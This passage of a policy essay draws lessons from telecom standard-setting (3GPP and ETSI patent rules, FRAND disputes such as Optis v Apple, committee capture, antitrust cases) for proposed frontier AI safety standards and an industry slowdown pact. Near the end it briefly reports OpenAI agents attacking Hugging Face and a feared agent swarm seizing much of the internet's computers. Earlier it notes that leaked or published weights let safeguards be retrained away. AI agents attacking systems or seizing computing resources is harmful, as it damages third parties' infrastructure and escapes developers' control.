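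### Could AI developers repair faults faster?

| Fault | Early warning | Repair | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones could not check the network | 3GPP's list in 1999 | 3G, in service from 2001 | 2G networks still lack the check |
| Weak A5/2 cipher | Research in 1999 and 2003 | Ban in phones by 2007 | A5/3 was still in testing in 2009 |
| Weak GEA-1 cipher | 3GPP judged it unfit for phones by 2013 | Ban in phones from 2013 | Current phones still had it in 2021 |
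| Permanent number sent unencrypted | 3GPP's list in 1999 | 5G, from Release 15 in 2018 | Optional for operators, and no help on 4G |
| Unprotected messages between networks | 3GPP's list in 1999 | Filters and partial replacements | US government report still found critical flaws in 2022 |

The mobile industry took four years to remove A5/2. If an AI fault took as long to fix, it could outlast many models. Epoch AI's measure of the best models' capabilities has been rising by about 14 points a year, so it would rise by about 56 points in four years.

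Developers can fairly reply that they have much more control over their products. Most people use a frontier model over the internet, on servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer can add a safeguard for all of them overnight or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A5/2 was much harder to remove because it was built into millions of other people's phones.

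But central control doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The Spanish operator could have encrypted its control messages by changing a setting in its own network. Anthropic withdrew its models because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls. A developer that finds a fault on its own has to weigh fixing it against losing sales.

Customers also get attached to old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many complained. Businesses have a practical reason to object, since a product they tested with one model may behave differently with the next. Developers therefore often keep several older models running, much as mobile operators keep 2G networks running.

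A standard could make better use of central control by setting deadlines for repairs. For example, if an outside researcher showed that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer might have three days to block that help or take the model offline. The standard should also require a record of every change to the safeguards, because a developer can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can add one.

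None of this works for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, have been published or stolen. Anyone with a copy can ignore the developer's updates and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Even 2G phones are easier to retire, because they stop working when the last compatible network closes. A downloaded model needs no network, so it will run for as long as somebody has a suitable computer.

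For open models, the important tests therefore have to come before release, and the laboratory should assume that users will remove every safeguard. It should also leave a safety margin, since better tools may make the same model more capable later. A standard could require developers of the most capable open models to offer them as an online service for several months before publishing the weights. Developers would lose some time and some of the advantage of being open, but they could still withdraw the model if users found a serious fault during those months.

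## Patents, licensing and trade secrets

Companies could expect no extra revenue from the A5/3 cipher, but a company whose radio invention gets into the standard can collect a royalty on nearly every compatible phone. Qualcomm earned more than $5 billion from licensing in its 2024 fiscal year. 3GPP pays nothing for the research behind its specifications. Baron and colleagues explain that standards bodies often let participants patent their contributions as an incentive to take part. Two of those three researchers worked for Qualcomm, so they had an interest in this account, but royalties clearly pay for much of the research. They also give patent owners a reason to send more engineers to the committees.

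A standard-essential patent is a patent that anyone implementing a standard must use. Its owner could in principle block every compatible product, so standards bodies ask the owner to promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

### The ETSI policy, step by step

3GPP members declare their patents to the regional bodies. The best-known patent policy is that of ETSI, the European body. Its members approved the policy in about 1994 after more than five years of intensive discussion, according to ETSI (2004). An annex to ETSI's rules sets out the procedure (ETSI, 2022).

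If a company proposes that an ETSI committee adopt a transmission-scheduling method on which it has applied for a patent, it must tell ETSI in good faith about any patent that might become essential. It must also make reasonable efforts to disclose patents that bear on other standards it is helping to write, though it need not search its own files for them. A patent is essential only if it is technically impossible to comply with the standard without infringing it, so a patent on the cheapest of several workable methods doesn't count.

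ETSI's director-general then asks the owner to promise in writing, within three months, to grant FRAND licences. The promise is irrevocable and also binds anyone who later buys the patent. The owner may limit it to companies that agree to license their own patents in return.

If an owner refuses to license a patent that the standard needs before ETSI publishes it, the members look for an alternative technology. If there is none, work on the standard stops. After publication, the members can vote to rewrite the standard so that it no longer needs the patent. If that fails, they can ask the European Commission to act, and the Commission may stop recognizing the standard.

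The procedure has detailed rules on refusals to license but almost none on price. ETSI regards licence terms as a commercial matter between companies and takes no position on how to interpret its own policy. If the companies can't agree on a fair price, a court has to decide.

### How the bargain goes wrong

Companies declare too many patents. A company that hides a patent and later demands royalties may have to answer to competition authorities, but one that declares too many risks very little. The declaration form in the current rules, ETSI (2026), covers any patent that the owner believes "may be or may become" essential. ETSI doesn't check the declarations, and it arranges a patent search only if European authorities ask and pay for it. A company can also make a general promise to license its patents without listing them. A phone maker therefore can't tell from ETSI's records how many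 licences it needs.

Patent owners can also demand higher royalties once an industry has committed to their technology, which economists call hold-up. Suppose one error-correcting code saves manufacturers 10 cents a phone compared with its rival. Before the committee chooses a code, the owner of the better one can charge at most 10 cents more than the rival's owner. Once manufacturers have designed their chips around the code, switching might cost them $5 a phone, and the owner could ask for almost that much. The FRAND promise is supposed to prevent this.

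But the promise makes it easier for manufacturers to delay paying, a practice called hold-out. A patent owner that has promised everyone a licence will find it harder to get a court to ban a phone. A manufacturer can therefore sell phones for years without paying, knowing that if it loses in court it may owe little more than it would have paid at the start.

Royalties that are reasonable individually can add up to an unreasonable total, a problem called royalty stacking. If 100 companies each charge a royalty of $1.20 on a $300 phone, which is 0.4 percent of the price, the manufacturer owes $120, or 40 percent.

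Stacking can hurt the owners too. Suppose 100 million people would buy a phone if there were no royalties, and each dollar of royalties deters a million of them. A company that owned all the patents would do best to charge $50, collecting $2.5 billion on 50 million phones. If nine owners held the patents and set their royalties separately, each would do best to charge $10 when the other eight did the same. Royalties would then total $90, only 10 million people would buy a phone, and the nine owners would collect $900 million in all. Each would charge too much because the other eight would lose most of the royalties on each lost sale.

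Companies actually pay less in total royalties than the sum of patent owners' asking prices, because large companies trade licences with each other, some owners never seek payment, and patent pools license many owners' patents together for one price.

### What is a 4G licence worth?

A recent case shows how little agreement there is on a fair price. Optis, which owns patents declared essential to 4G, sued Apple in London in 2019. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*, earlier trials and appeals established that all seven patents Optis relied on were valid and that Apple had infringed six of them. The two companies continued to dispute the price.

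The trial judge rejected both sides' accounting evidence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Optis v Apple*, the judge estimated the royalty for all 4G patents together by averaging figures from 19 licences, 18 of them Apple's, and gave Optis 0.38 percent of it. The Court of Appeal found the averaging economically unjustifiable. It worked from the most comparable licences instead and arrived at $0.15 per device, for a total almost nine times the trial judge's.

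If 0.38 percent of the patents are worth $0.15, all of them are worth about $39. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) gives a similar figure for the appeal ruling, about $40 a device, compared with the $6 that Apple says the trial judge's figure implied. Total royalties of $40 would be 5 percent of the price of an $800 phone but 40 percent of the price of a $100 phone.

| Court | Award to Optis |
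|---|---|
| Texas, 2020 | $506 million |
| Texas, 2021 retrial | $300 million, later vacated on appeal |
| High Court, London, 2023 | $56.43 million |
| Court of Appeal, London, 2025 | $502 million |
| Texas, 2026 | Nothing |
| UK Supreme Court, December 2026 | Neither London award stands; the High Court must set a new rate |

The Texas results come from ip fray's *Apple’s Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026). They aren't directly comparable with the London results because the American juries assessed damages under US patents, while the English courts set the price of a worldwide licence.

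*UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the Supreme Court's decision on 2 December was unanimous. According to *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (Claims Journal, 2026), the judges held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to rely on Optis's licence with Google, to give patent owners the top of any range of FRAND rates, and to disregard the usual six-year time limit on claims. Applying the time limit may encourage hold-out, since a manufacturer that delays long enough could avoid paying for its oldest sales, though a patent owner can prevent this by suing sooner.

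More than seven years after Optis sued Apple, it is still unclear how much Apple owes. An AI standard that required "reasonable" safeguards would similarly leave judges to decide what "reasonable" means, and a developer could release many models before they did.

### Europe's abandoned reform

In April 2023, the European Commission proposed a regulation to make royalties more predictable. The European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation* describes the proposed public register of essential patents, with checks on whether they were essential. Experts would give opinions on the total royalty for a standard, and companies would go through conciliation before a lawsuit. These measures addressed over-declaration and royalty stacking fairly directly.

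Parliament backed the plan in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83, but the member states' governments never agreed on a position. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the plan, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (O'Keeffe and Heron, 2025, *European Commission withdraws SEP regulation*). Nine governments asked for the discussions to continue, but the Commission formally withdrew the plan in October.

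Parliament has sued the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that the Commission ended the legislative process without legitimate grounds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 14 November 2025*, 2026). Members voted 334 to 294 to support the lawsuit (Euronews, 2025). ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision to withdraw SEP* (2026) predicts no decision before 2027, and even if Parliament wins, the governments would still have to agree. Britain has more modest plans to make licensing more transparent through guidelines and administrative procedures (Brachmann, *UK Government to Explore ‘Court-Anchored’ FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases*, 2026).

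### Do standards bodies choose good technology?

These problems would be easier to accept if the system produced good standards. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, Rysman and Simcoe looked for evidence in patent citations, which show how often later patents refer to an earlier one. They collected 1,664 disclosures that companies made to ANSI, the ITU and two other bodies between 1971 and 2006, and identified 724 US patents in them.

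Even before disclosure, these patents were cited at about twice the average rate, which suggests that standards bodies choose, or at least attract, important technology. Citations rose a further 19 to 47 percent after disclosure, which suggests that becoming part of a standard makes a technology more valuable.

The second finding is less certain. Rysman and Simcoe couldn't see whether each proposal became a standard or whether the patent was essential to it, and companies may disclose a patent just as the technology is about to become widely used anyway. But if the effect is real, part of what a patent owner can charge comes from the committee's choice rather than the invention, so the worry about hold-up is justified.

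The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the chip designer Rambus depended on this distinction. The agency alleged that Rambus had gained market power by concealing relevant patents from a standards body. Rambus replied that its technology was better and that the body would have chosen it anyway. An appeals court set aside the agency's order in 2008. Hold-up is hard to prove because proof depends on what a committee would have done if it had known more.

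An AI standards body could judge whether it had chosen good safety tests by recording how often a test revealed a problem that later occurred in real use, since citations wouldn't measure this.

### Who would pay for an AI safety test?

A phone maker pays royalties on the patents in a telecom standard because using the standard lets it sell phones. An AI developer could patent a safety test and charge rivals for running it, but the test would bring them no sales. A royalty would give them another reason to skip it. A standards body wants every developer to run a good test, so it should prefer one that is free of royalties.

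Somebody has to pay for developing a safety test. Suppose a test for biological-weapons risks costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers, because it saves them from building inferior tests of their own. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single developer will spend $10 million to gain $4 million. If the inventor could use a patent to charge the other four $2 million each, it would collect $8 million and gain $4 million from using the test itself, for a total of $12 million. The five could also each pay $2 million into a common fund, which would cover the cost without anyone having to enforce a patent.

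Some developers would contribute anyway. A company whose own test becomes the standard doesn't have to change its procedures, and it can show customers that others trust its work. Companies in telecom and computing have invested heavily in standards. Rysman and Simcoe cite an estimate that IBM spent $500 million developing them in 2005. But a developer has little reason to contribute a test that its own models would fail.

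Some standards bodies already do without royalties. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, generally requires participants to license essential patents for free. Its members can afford this because they earn money from websites, browsers and advertising. ETSI's rules on software are a better model for AI than its patent policy, since many AI tests are largely software. A member that contributes code to an ETSI standard must let others use it for free to check whether their products comply. It can charge FRAND royalties for use of the code in products, but only if it says so when it contributes the code.

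A patent pledge is simpler still, because a developer can make one without waiting for a committee. In 2014 Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its electric-car patents in good faith, and an AI developer could make the same promise about its safety patents. That would remove a legal risk for rivals, but they would still have to work out how to build the safeguards, and the developer would earn no licensing income to fund new ones.

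Royalty-free licences and pledges don't solve the problem of the $10 million test, so a body that relied on them would also need a budget. Governments already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, as open source in 2024. Public funding suits tests that no developer would want to write, but it depends on political support and on salaries that compete with those developers offer.

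A compulsory levy on developers would provide steadier funding, and it would partly answer Nguyen and colleagues' objection to industry money. If a law set each company's share in proportion to its AI revenue, a developer couldn't withhold money from a body that wrote a strict test. SAFA has no law behind it, so it would have to rely on members that can stop paying.

### Knowledge that nobody can publish

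Even a well-funded committee might not get the information it needs. An inventor must publish an invention to patent it, and in return the law protects it for about 20 years, but a trade secret is protected only while it stays secret. ETSI's policy requires members to disclose patents but not trade secrets or confidential information, so it can't make a company reveal how it filters training data.

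ETSI committees can accept confidential documents if the chair agrees, but once the information appears in a published standard, ETSI and its members treat it as public. That suits radio standards, because manufacturers need to read them to use them. But if a standard included the details of an AI developer's safeguard, publishing it would reveal the developer's trade secret and help people get around the safeguard.

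An AI standard could include such material in a restricted annex that only approved people may see. Who gets approved should depend on why the material is secret.

| Material | What publication could do | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The design of a safeguard | Help rivals copy it and attackers find gaps | Accredited auditors, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Questions about making dangerous viruses | Teach readers how to do harm | Government laboratories and vetted evaluators |
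| Tasks in a simulated network | Let developers train models to pass | Laboratories at first, then everyone once the tasks are out of use |
| The test method and passing score | Help developers prepare, but do little direct harm | Everyone |

Developers shouldn't decide alone which reason applies, because a company could claim that disclosing a weak safeguard would be dangerous when it would only be embarrassing. An independent reviewer with access to the material could check the company's claim.

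Telecom's experience with restricted documents is discouraging. Many police forces use a radio system called TETRA, whose ciphers ETSI kept confidential from the 1990s. Dutch researchers reconstructed the ciphers from a radio and reported in 2023 that one reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can search. ETSI then decided to publish the ciphers. As with GEA-1, secrecy had done more to hide the weakness than to protect users. A restricted annex therefore needs outside reviewers from the start, including some whose job is to break the test.

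Cipher designers publish the method and keep only the key secret. AI tests can partly follow this principle. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier, a program that flags conversations that may concern nuclear weapons. The agency's experts gave the company a shareable list of warning signs, which it used to generate test examples. The government kept the most sensitive knowledge to itself, and the company didn't need it. Other developers could build similar classifiers from the same list, so a public agency may be a better source for this part of a standard than any competitor.

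### Free access to standards with legal force

Secrecy also causes problems when a standard has legal effects. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the copyright of standards bodies, which commonly sell copies to help cover their costs. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

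A body that writes a harmonised standard for AI can't count on income from selling it, although the ruling didn't abolish copyright in standards. This would have little effect on 3GPP and ETSI, which already give their specifications away. CEN and CENELEC depend more on sales through their national members, so they may need more money from governments or industry if access is free.

EU law on access to documents allows a stronger public interest to override commercial interests like those in the toy case, but not public security. The Commission could therefore probably refuse to release questions about dangerous viruses. But a developer would then gain a legal presumption of compliance by passing a test that the public couldn't read. It would be better to keep the questions out of the standard. The published text could name the danger, the test method, the passing score and the laboratories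 that hold the questions, so that anyone could see what the law required.

The same issue could soon arise for tests written outside the official bodies. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to allow wider use of external technical specifications, under defined conditions. If companies could use a specification from a body like SAFA to help show that they complied with EU law, the court's reasoning would be a strong argument for making it free to read. SAFA's members would then have to decide which methods they were willing to publish before offering any for that purpose.

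## The influence of large vendors and the limits of competition law

Any company can join 3GPP and submit proposals, but a few large ones write most of the standard. Baron and colleagues counted 492 firms that sent people to its meetings. Nine of them submitted 60 percent of all contributions from 2005 to 2013, and 161 submitted none. A body for frontier AI would start out even more concentrated, because so few companies build frontier models.

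### Paying to be in the room

Committee work takes a lot of staff time. Delegates spent about 3.45 million hours in working group meetings between 2005 and 2014, equivalent to roughly 170 people working full time for ten years. At the Maastricht meetings in August 2024, a company needed 16 engineers to have one in each working group. A small member has to choose one or two groups and read about the others afterwards.

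The concentration of contributions among firms varies with the kind of work. The ten most active firms in the group that sets requirements for new services wrote 47 percent of its contributions, while the ten most active in one of the groups that write core network protocols wrote 79 percent. Companies also gain influence by sponsoring projects. The most active sponsor backed 1,815 of the 2,465 projects whose supporters Baron and colleagues could identify.

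A small group of companies also did most of the work on 5G standards. In 2020, the research firm Strategy Analytics studied 13 companies' work on 3GPP's Releases 15 and 16. Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions* reports that these 13, out of more than 600 members, supplied more than 78 percent of the 5G papers and led 77 percent of the 5G projects. The company that leads a project usually supplies its rapporteur, who can influence the wording of compromises in the draft.

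The number of papers a company submits is a crude measure of its influence, since it can split one idea into several papers. Qualcomm has complained about "gaming" of the 5G process. Huawei contributed the most papers, but Nokia had the highest share of its papers approved. Baron and colleagues suggest that comparing approval rates between large and small firms could help show whether the process is fair. The 27 percent approval rate they report covers all firms together, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

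### Agreements made before the meeting

Companies do much of their bargaining in outside industry associations, where they can gather support for a proposal before 3GPP considers it. In 2002, Motorola belonged to 35 wireless organizations, including 3GPP. Fees, travel and staff for each one could cost millions of dollars a year.

*Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen 2005) examined whether firms with more outside memberships had more influence inside 3GPP. It compared the memberships of 122 member firms, about half the total, in 2000 with the positions they held and the change requests they got approved over the next two years. After adjusting for firm size, patents, industry and region, each additional membership was associated with about 25 percent more chair and vice-chair positions. Well-connected firms also got a larger share of their change requests approved. The study couldn't show that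 the memberships caused this influence, because firms that cared a lot about the standard might have both joined more associations and worked harder in 3GPP.

Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, made a better attempt by following firms over time. The study used a merger between industry consortia and the arrival of Asian firms as natural experiments, since both changed firms' connections for reasons most firms didn't control. Membership in consortia led firms to contribute more to new specifications, and the contacts they made there helped with change requests. This is fairly good evidence that the consortia themselves matter, though the data come from 3GPP's early years. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that the effect also runs the other way, since firms contribute to committees partly to improve their position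 in the network of cooperating companies.

Agreeing in advance can save time because proposals arrive better prepared, but it can also leave the open committee with little to decide. Once several large companies have spent a year on a proposal, a small firm will struggle to persuade them to start again. Leiponen therefore recommended keeping consortia open to the whole industry, with fees that small companies can afford.

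The same thing could happen with the frontier AI standard that INCITS is drafting. Academics and civil society groups can join the committee, but the large developers also meet in the Frontier Model Forum and may soon meet in SAFA. If they arrive at INCITS with an agreed text, the other members could spend most of their time commenting on it. INCITS could reduce this advantage by asking the developers for their earlier drafts and the alternatives they rejected.

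### Who becomes chair

A chair decides which papers a 3GPP group discusses, whether the group has reached consensus and when to call a vote. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) asked whether people get these jobs because of who they are or who they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the internet standards body IETF. Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research center where Baron worked.

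The five companies that attended most across both bodies were Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm. From 2014 to 2017 their employees made up 25 percent of 3GPP attendees but 45 percent of chairs and vice chairs. The 20 most active organizations held 82 percent of these positions. On average, the chairs had first attended 3GPP more than 12 years earlier, compared with about eight years for attendees in general, and they had about three and a half times as many recent patents.

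To separate the two explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia compared 110 newly appointed 3GPP chairs with everyone else who had attended the same group in the previous year. The odds of appointment were about 3.6 times as high for employees of the top five companies as for people from companies outside the top 20. Adjusting for experience and patents reduced the ratio to about 2.1. The company's general involvement in standards, including how many people it sent, could explain the remaining difference.

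Baron and Kanevskaia also tracked people who changed employers, some because another company had bought theirs. Moving to a leading company consistently improved a person's chances at the IETF, but not at 3GPP. This is surprising, because people take part in the IETF as individuals, while 3GPP delegates openly represent their companies. They suggest that 3GPP's explicit rules on balance may let merit count for more than it does in a body that treats everyone as independent.

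I don't think these results rule out the influence of large companies, because an engineer can gain 12 years of experience at 3GPP only if an employer keeps paying for the trips. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that they can't separate a person's own ability from the opportunities an employer provided.

### Expertise or capture?

Capture means control of a rule-making body by the firms it is meant to bind, or by the largest of them. The fact that a few firms do most of the work doesn't alone prove capture, because the companies that build base stations know most about them, and many members join 3GPP mainly to learn what is coming. In 2000, only 58 of its more than 300 member firms helped to sponsor a project. A small manufacturer that never submits a paper can still read the finished specifications for free and build from them.

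But some evidence suggests that the size of a technology's backers can matter more than its quality. Leiponen summarizes an early study of standards committees, Weiss and Sirbu (1990), which found that a technology was more likely to be chosen if its backers were large and submitted many papers. Technical superiority made no significant difference.

3GPP's largest members include network operators as well as manufacturers, which gives it a protection that an AI body would lack. The operators have to buy what the manufacturers design, so they have good reason to oppose a feature that adds royalties without improving the network. In Leiponen's 2005 data, operators held significantly more chairs than comparable firms in other industries. AI developers compete with each other too, but all of them would save money if a safety test were easy. A committee could therefore include every developer,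 with none dominating the others, and still write a weak test. 3GPP wrote a similarly weak requirement when it let operators choose whether to hide their subscribers' permanent numbers.

### 3GPP's rules for its leaders

3GPP has rules to stop one company or region from controlling its committees, which Baron and Kanevskaia describe as they stood in April 2021. Members elect chairs by secret ballot for two years, normally with a limit of two terms. A candidate needs 71 percent of the vote to win in the first round. If nobody gets that, the leading candidates go to a second ballot. A group's chair and vice chairs can't come from the same region, regional standards body or group of companies, and the same restriction applies to their successors.

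A candidate for chair of a 3GPP group needs a letter from their employer supporting them and promising that they will follow competition law. Chairs who move to another company need a new letter and usually the group's consent to stay on. All chairs must act impartially in the interests of 3GPP, and members can dismiss them by secret vote if they do the job badly.

These rules have gaps. A chair whose term has ended can stand for vice chair, and the limits on region and company don't apply if nobody else is available. Impartiality is also hard to enforce, since a chair can help their employer simply by putting a rival's paper last on the agenda, which could matter a good deal because groups often run out of time.

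Copying the leadership rules would do little for SAFA if it had only three members. If the chair and two vice chairs had to come from different companies, each founder would always hold one of the three positions, and rotation would only change which one. Three companies run from the United States and Britain could not provide regional balance. With so few members, SAFA would have to recruit its leaders from outside those companies and bar them from working for a developer for some time after their terms ended.

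### Three lawsuits over standards

Competition law gives outsiders a way to challenge a standards body. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Courts usually accept technical standards because the standards' benefits outweigh the loss of competition, but they look closely at how a committee reached its decision.

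*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a letter interpreting the society's safety rules for boilers, which need a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay and had just won a major customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the rules. He and the chairman helped write a question to the society about time delays, and the chairman then drafted the society's reply. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

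An AI body would have to answer similar questions, such as whether a start-up's new safeguard satisfies a requirement written with older safeguards in mind. After *Hydrolevel*, an employee of a rival developer should have no part in that decision. The ruling gives the body a financial reason to enforce that exclusion, since it could have to pay damages for its volunteers' misconduct.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring in more buildings. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers had not broken the association's rules. They argued that the law protected them as it protects companies that lobby a government, since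 many states and cities adopted the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose voters included companies with money at stake.

The steel companies also said that burning plastic pipes could give off toxic fumes. A safety argument can be sincere, or even correct, and still serve a company's commercial interests. The court allowed companies to make such arguments on their merits, but not to win by packing the meeting with their own supporters. An AI developer could likewise argue that open models are dangerous, as long as it didn't pack the committee making the decision.

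In 2011, TruePosition sued 3GPP, ETSI, Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent. TruePosition sold equipment that located mobile phones, for example during emergency calls, by comparing when a phone's signal reached different receivers. It alleged that the three companies had used their positions as chairs to keep this method out of a 4G release that included the method they preferred. A judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2012 but allowed a more detailed version to proceed that August. The case ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the chairs had acted unfairly. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, the governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI had not found that the chair's decisions broke their procedures.

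TruePosition's method entered the standard two releases later. A delay that long can ruin a small company, and a lawsuit may take even longer, so competition law is better at discouraging abuse than at repairing the damage.

A US law passed in 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm to competition, and a body that has notified the government of its work owes actual damages rather than triple. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and decide by consensus. INCITS follows procedures of this kind. SAFA might not qualify if three developers ran it alone, and even if it did, the law wouldn't protect the companies on its committees.

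### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

3GPP publishes attendance lists with employers' names, so outsiders can count its delegates by company. The European committee writing standards for the AI Act does not disclose its experts' employers this way. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence, reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of the 143 committee members it identified came from companies or consultancies.

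The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because courts treat them as part of EU law. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

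In its reply, the European Commission described standards as a private, market-driven activity. It had already told the group that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But it defended its supervision of the result. Seven officials follow the committee as observers, about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect. The standards bodies must also report every six months on how they have included small companies and groups representing society.

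The Commission's review can catch a standard that fails to meet the law's requirements. It is less useful when two tests would both satisfy the law and the committee picks the one that suits its largest members. Someone who knew which companies had argued for that test would be more likely to notice. Publishing an attendance list takes almost no effort, so the AI committee has little excuse for being less open than 3GPP about who takes part.

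### The charge against SAFA

Critics say SAFA's founders would use safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote that the leading companies' safety proposals would let "market-dominant" firms write the industry's rules. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) also reports a concern that SAFA could shut out developers of open models.

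Even a fair test can favor large companies. If a full set of safety tests costs $5 million, that is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 5 percent for one that earns $100 million. Requirements can also disadvantage open models. A rule that developers must monitor every conversation would effectively ban them, since a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. A rule that a model must not help users make a biological weapon, even after retraining, would be harder for open models to meet than for closed ones, but it would address a danger that open models pose.

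The founders have some answers. Hassabis's original plan exempted models below a capability threshold and gave open-source developers seats on the board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has acknowledged that his company's support for regulation brings accusations of regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". He also committed the company to admit outside evaluators before its rivals had to. A company that only wanted to burden others would be unlikely to start with itself, though a rich company can bear the cost more easily.

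SAFA's founders were considering leaving small and open developers out of the first round, which would spare those developers the expense. But if their models later became capable enough to be covered, they would have to follow rules that others had written. SAFA could give them votes before it applies any requirement to them, and help pay for their tests. If a requirement prescribes a particular method when another would give the same protection, SAFA should also explain why.

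### Agreeing on a test and agreeing to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for more than common tests. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers within six to 12 months. According to Mills, some security experts called this forecast far-fetched.

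Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" would slow progress without stopping training. It has three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models show more of what can go wrong, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

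Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. If everyone slows down together, the leader is likely to stay in front. The companies would also save money. If four developers each spent $20 billion a year on training to keep up with one another and agreed to halve that, each could save $10 billion a year without losing its place. Their customers would get weaker models than they otherwise would.

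Competition law treats the two halves of Amodei's second step differently. Developers that agree on a test for biological-weapons risks can still compete to pass it first and to build the best model, but agreeing on how fast to improve their models limits that competition. Good intentions are a weak defense for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, despite the society's argument that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

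A European case shows that the same companies can cooperate both legally and illegally. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' cooperation on technical matters, such as a standard filler neck for the fluid used to clean the exhaust. A standards body for AI could do similar harm if its members agreed not to exceed the minimum safeguards.

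Many proposals fall between a test and a slowdown. The table gives a rough ranking under US law, assuming that no statute requires or exempts the agreement.

| What developers agree on | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for test results | Very little | Low |
| The same test, with each company deciding how to respond | Some added cost | Low |
| Warnings about new attacks on their models | Little, if they leave out business plans | Low |
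| No release until a model passes | Can delay products and exclude rivals | Moderate; higher if the test is unnecessary or unfair |
| A fixed testing period for every model | Delays every product, even one that is ready | Moderate to high |
| A limit on training or on the rate of progress | Directly restricts product improvement | High |

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court six days after the essay appeared. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop it. The complaint relies on the executives' own statements, calling the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked documents and doesn't deny that the safety concerns are real.

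Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. But working together on a standards body doesn't prove an agreement to slow down, and executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything. SAFA's founders would face less legal risk if they kept any discussion of pace out of its committees and published the minutes.

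### Would an exemption help?

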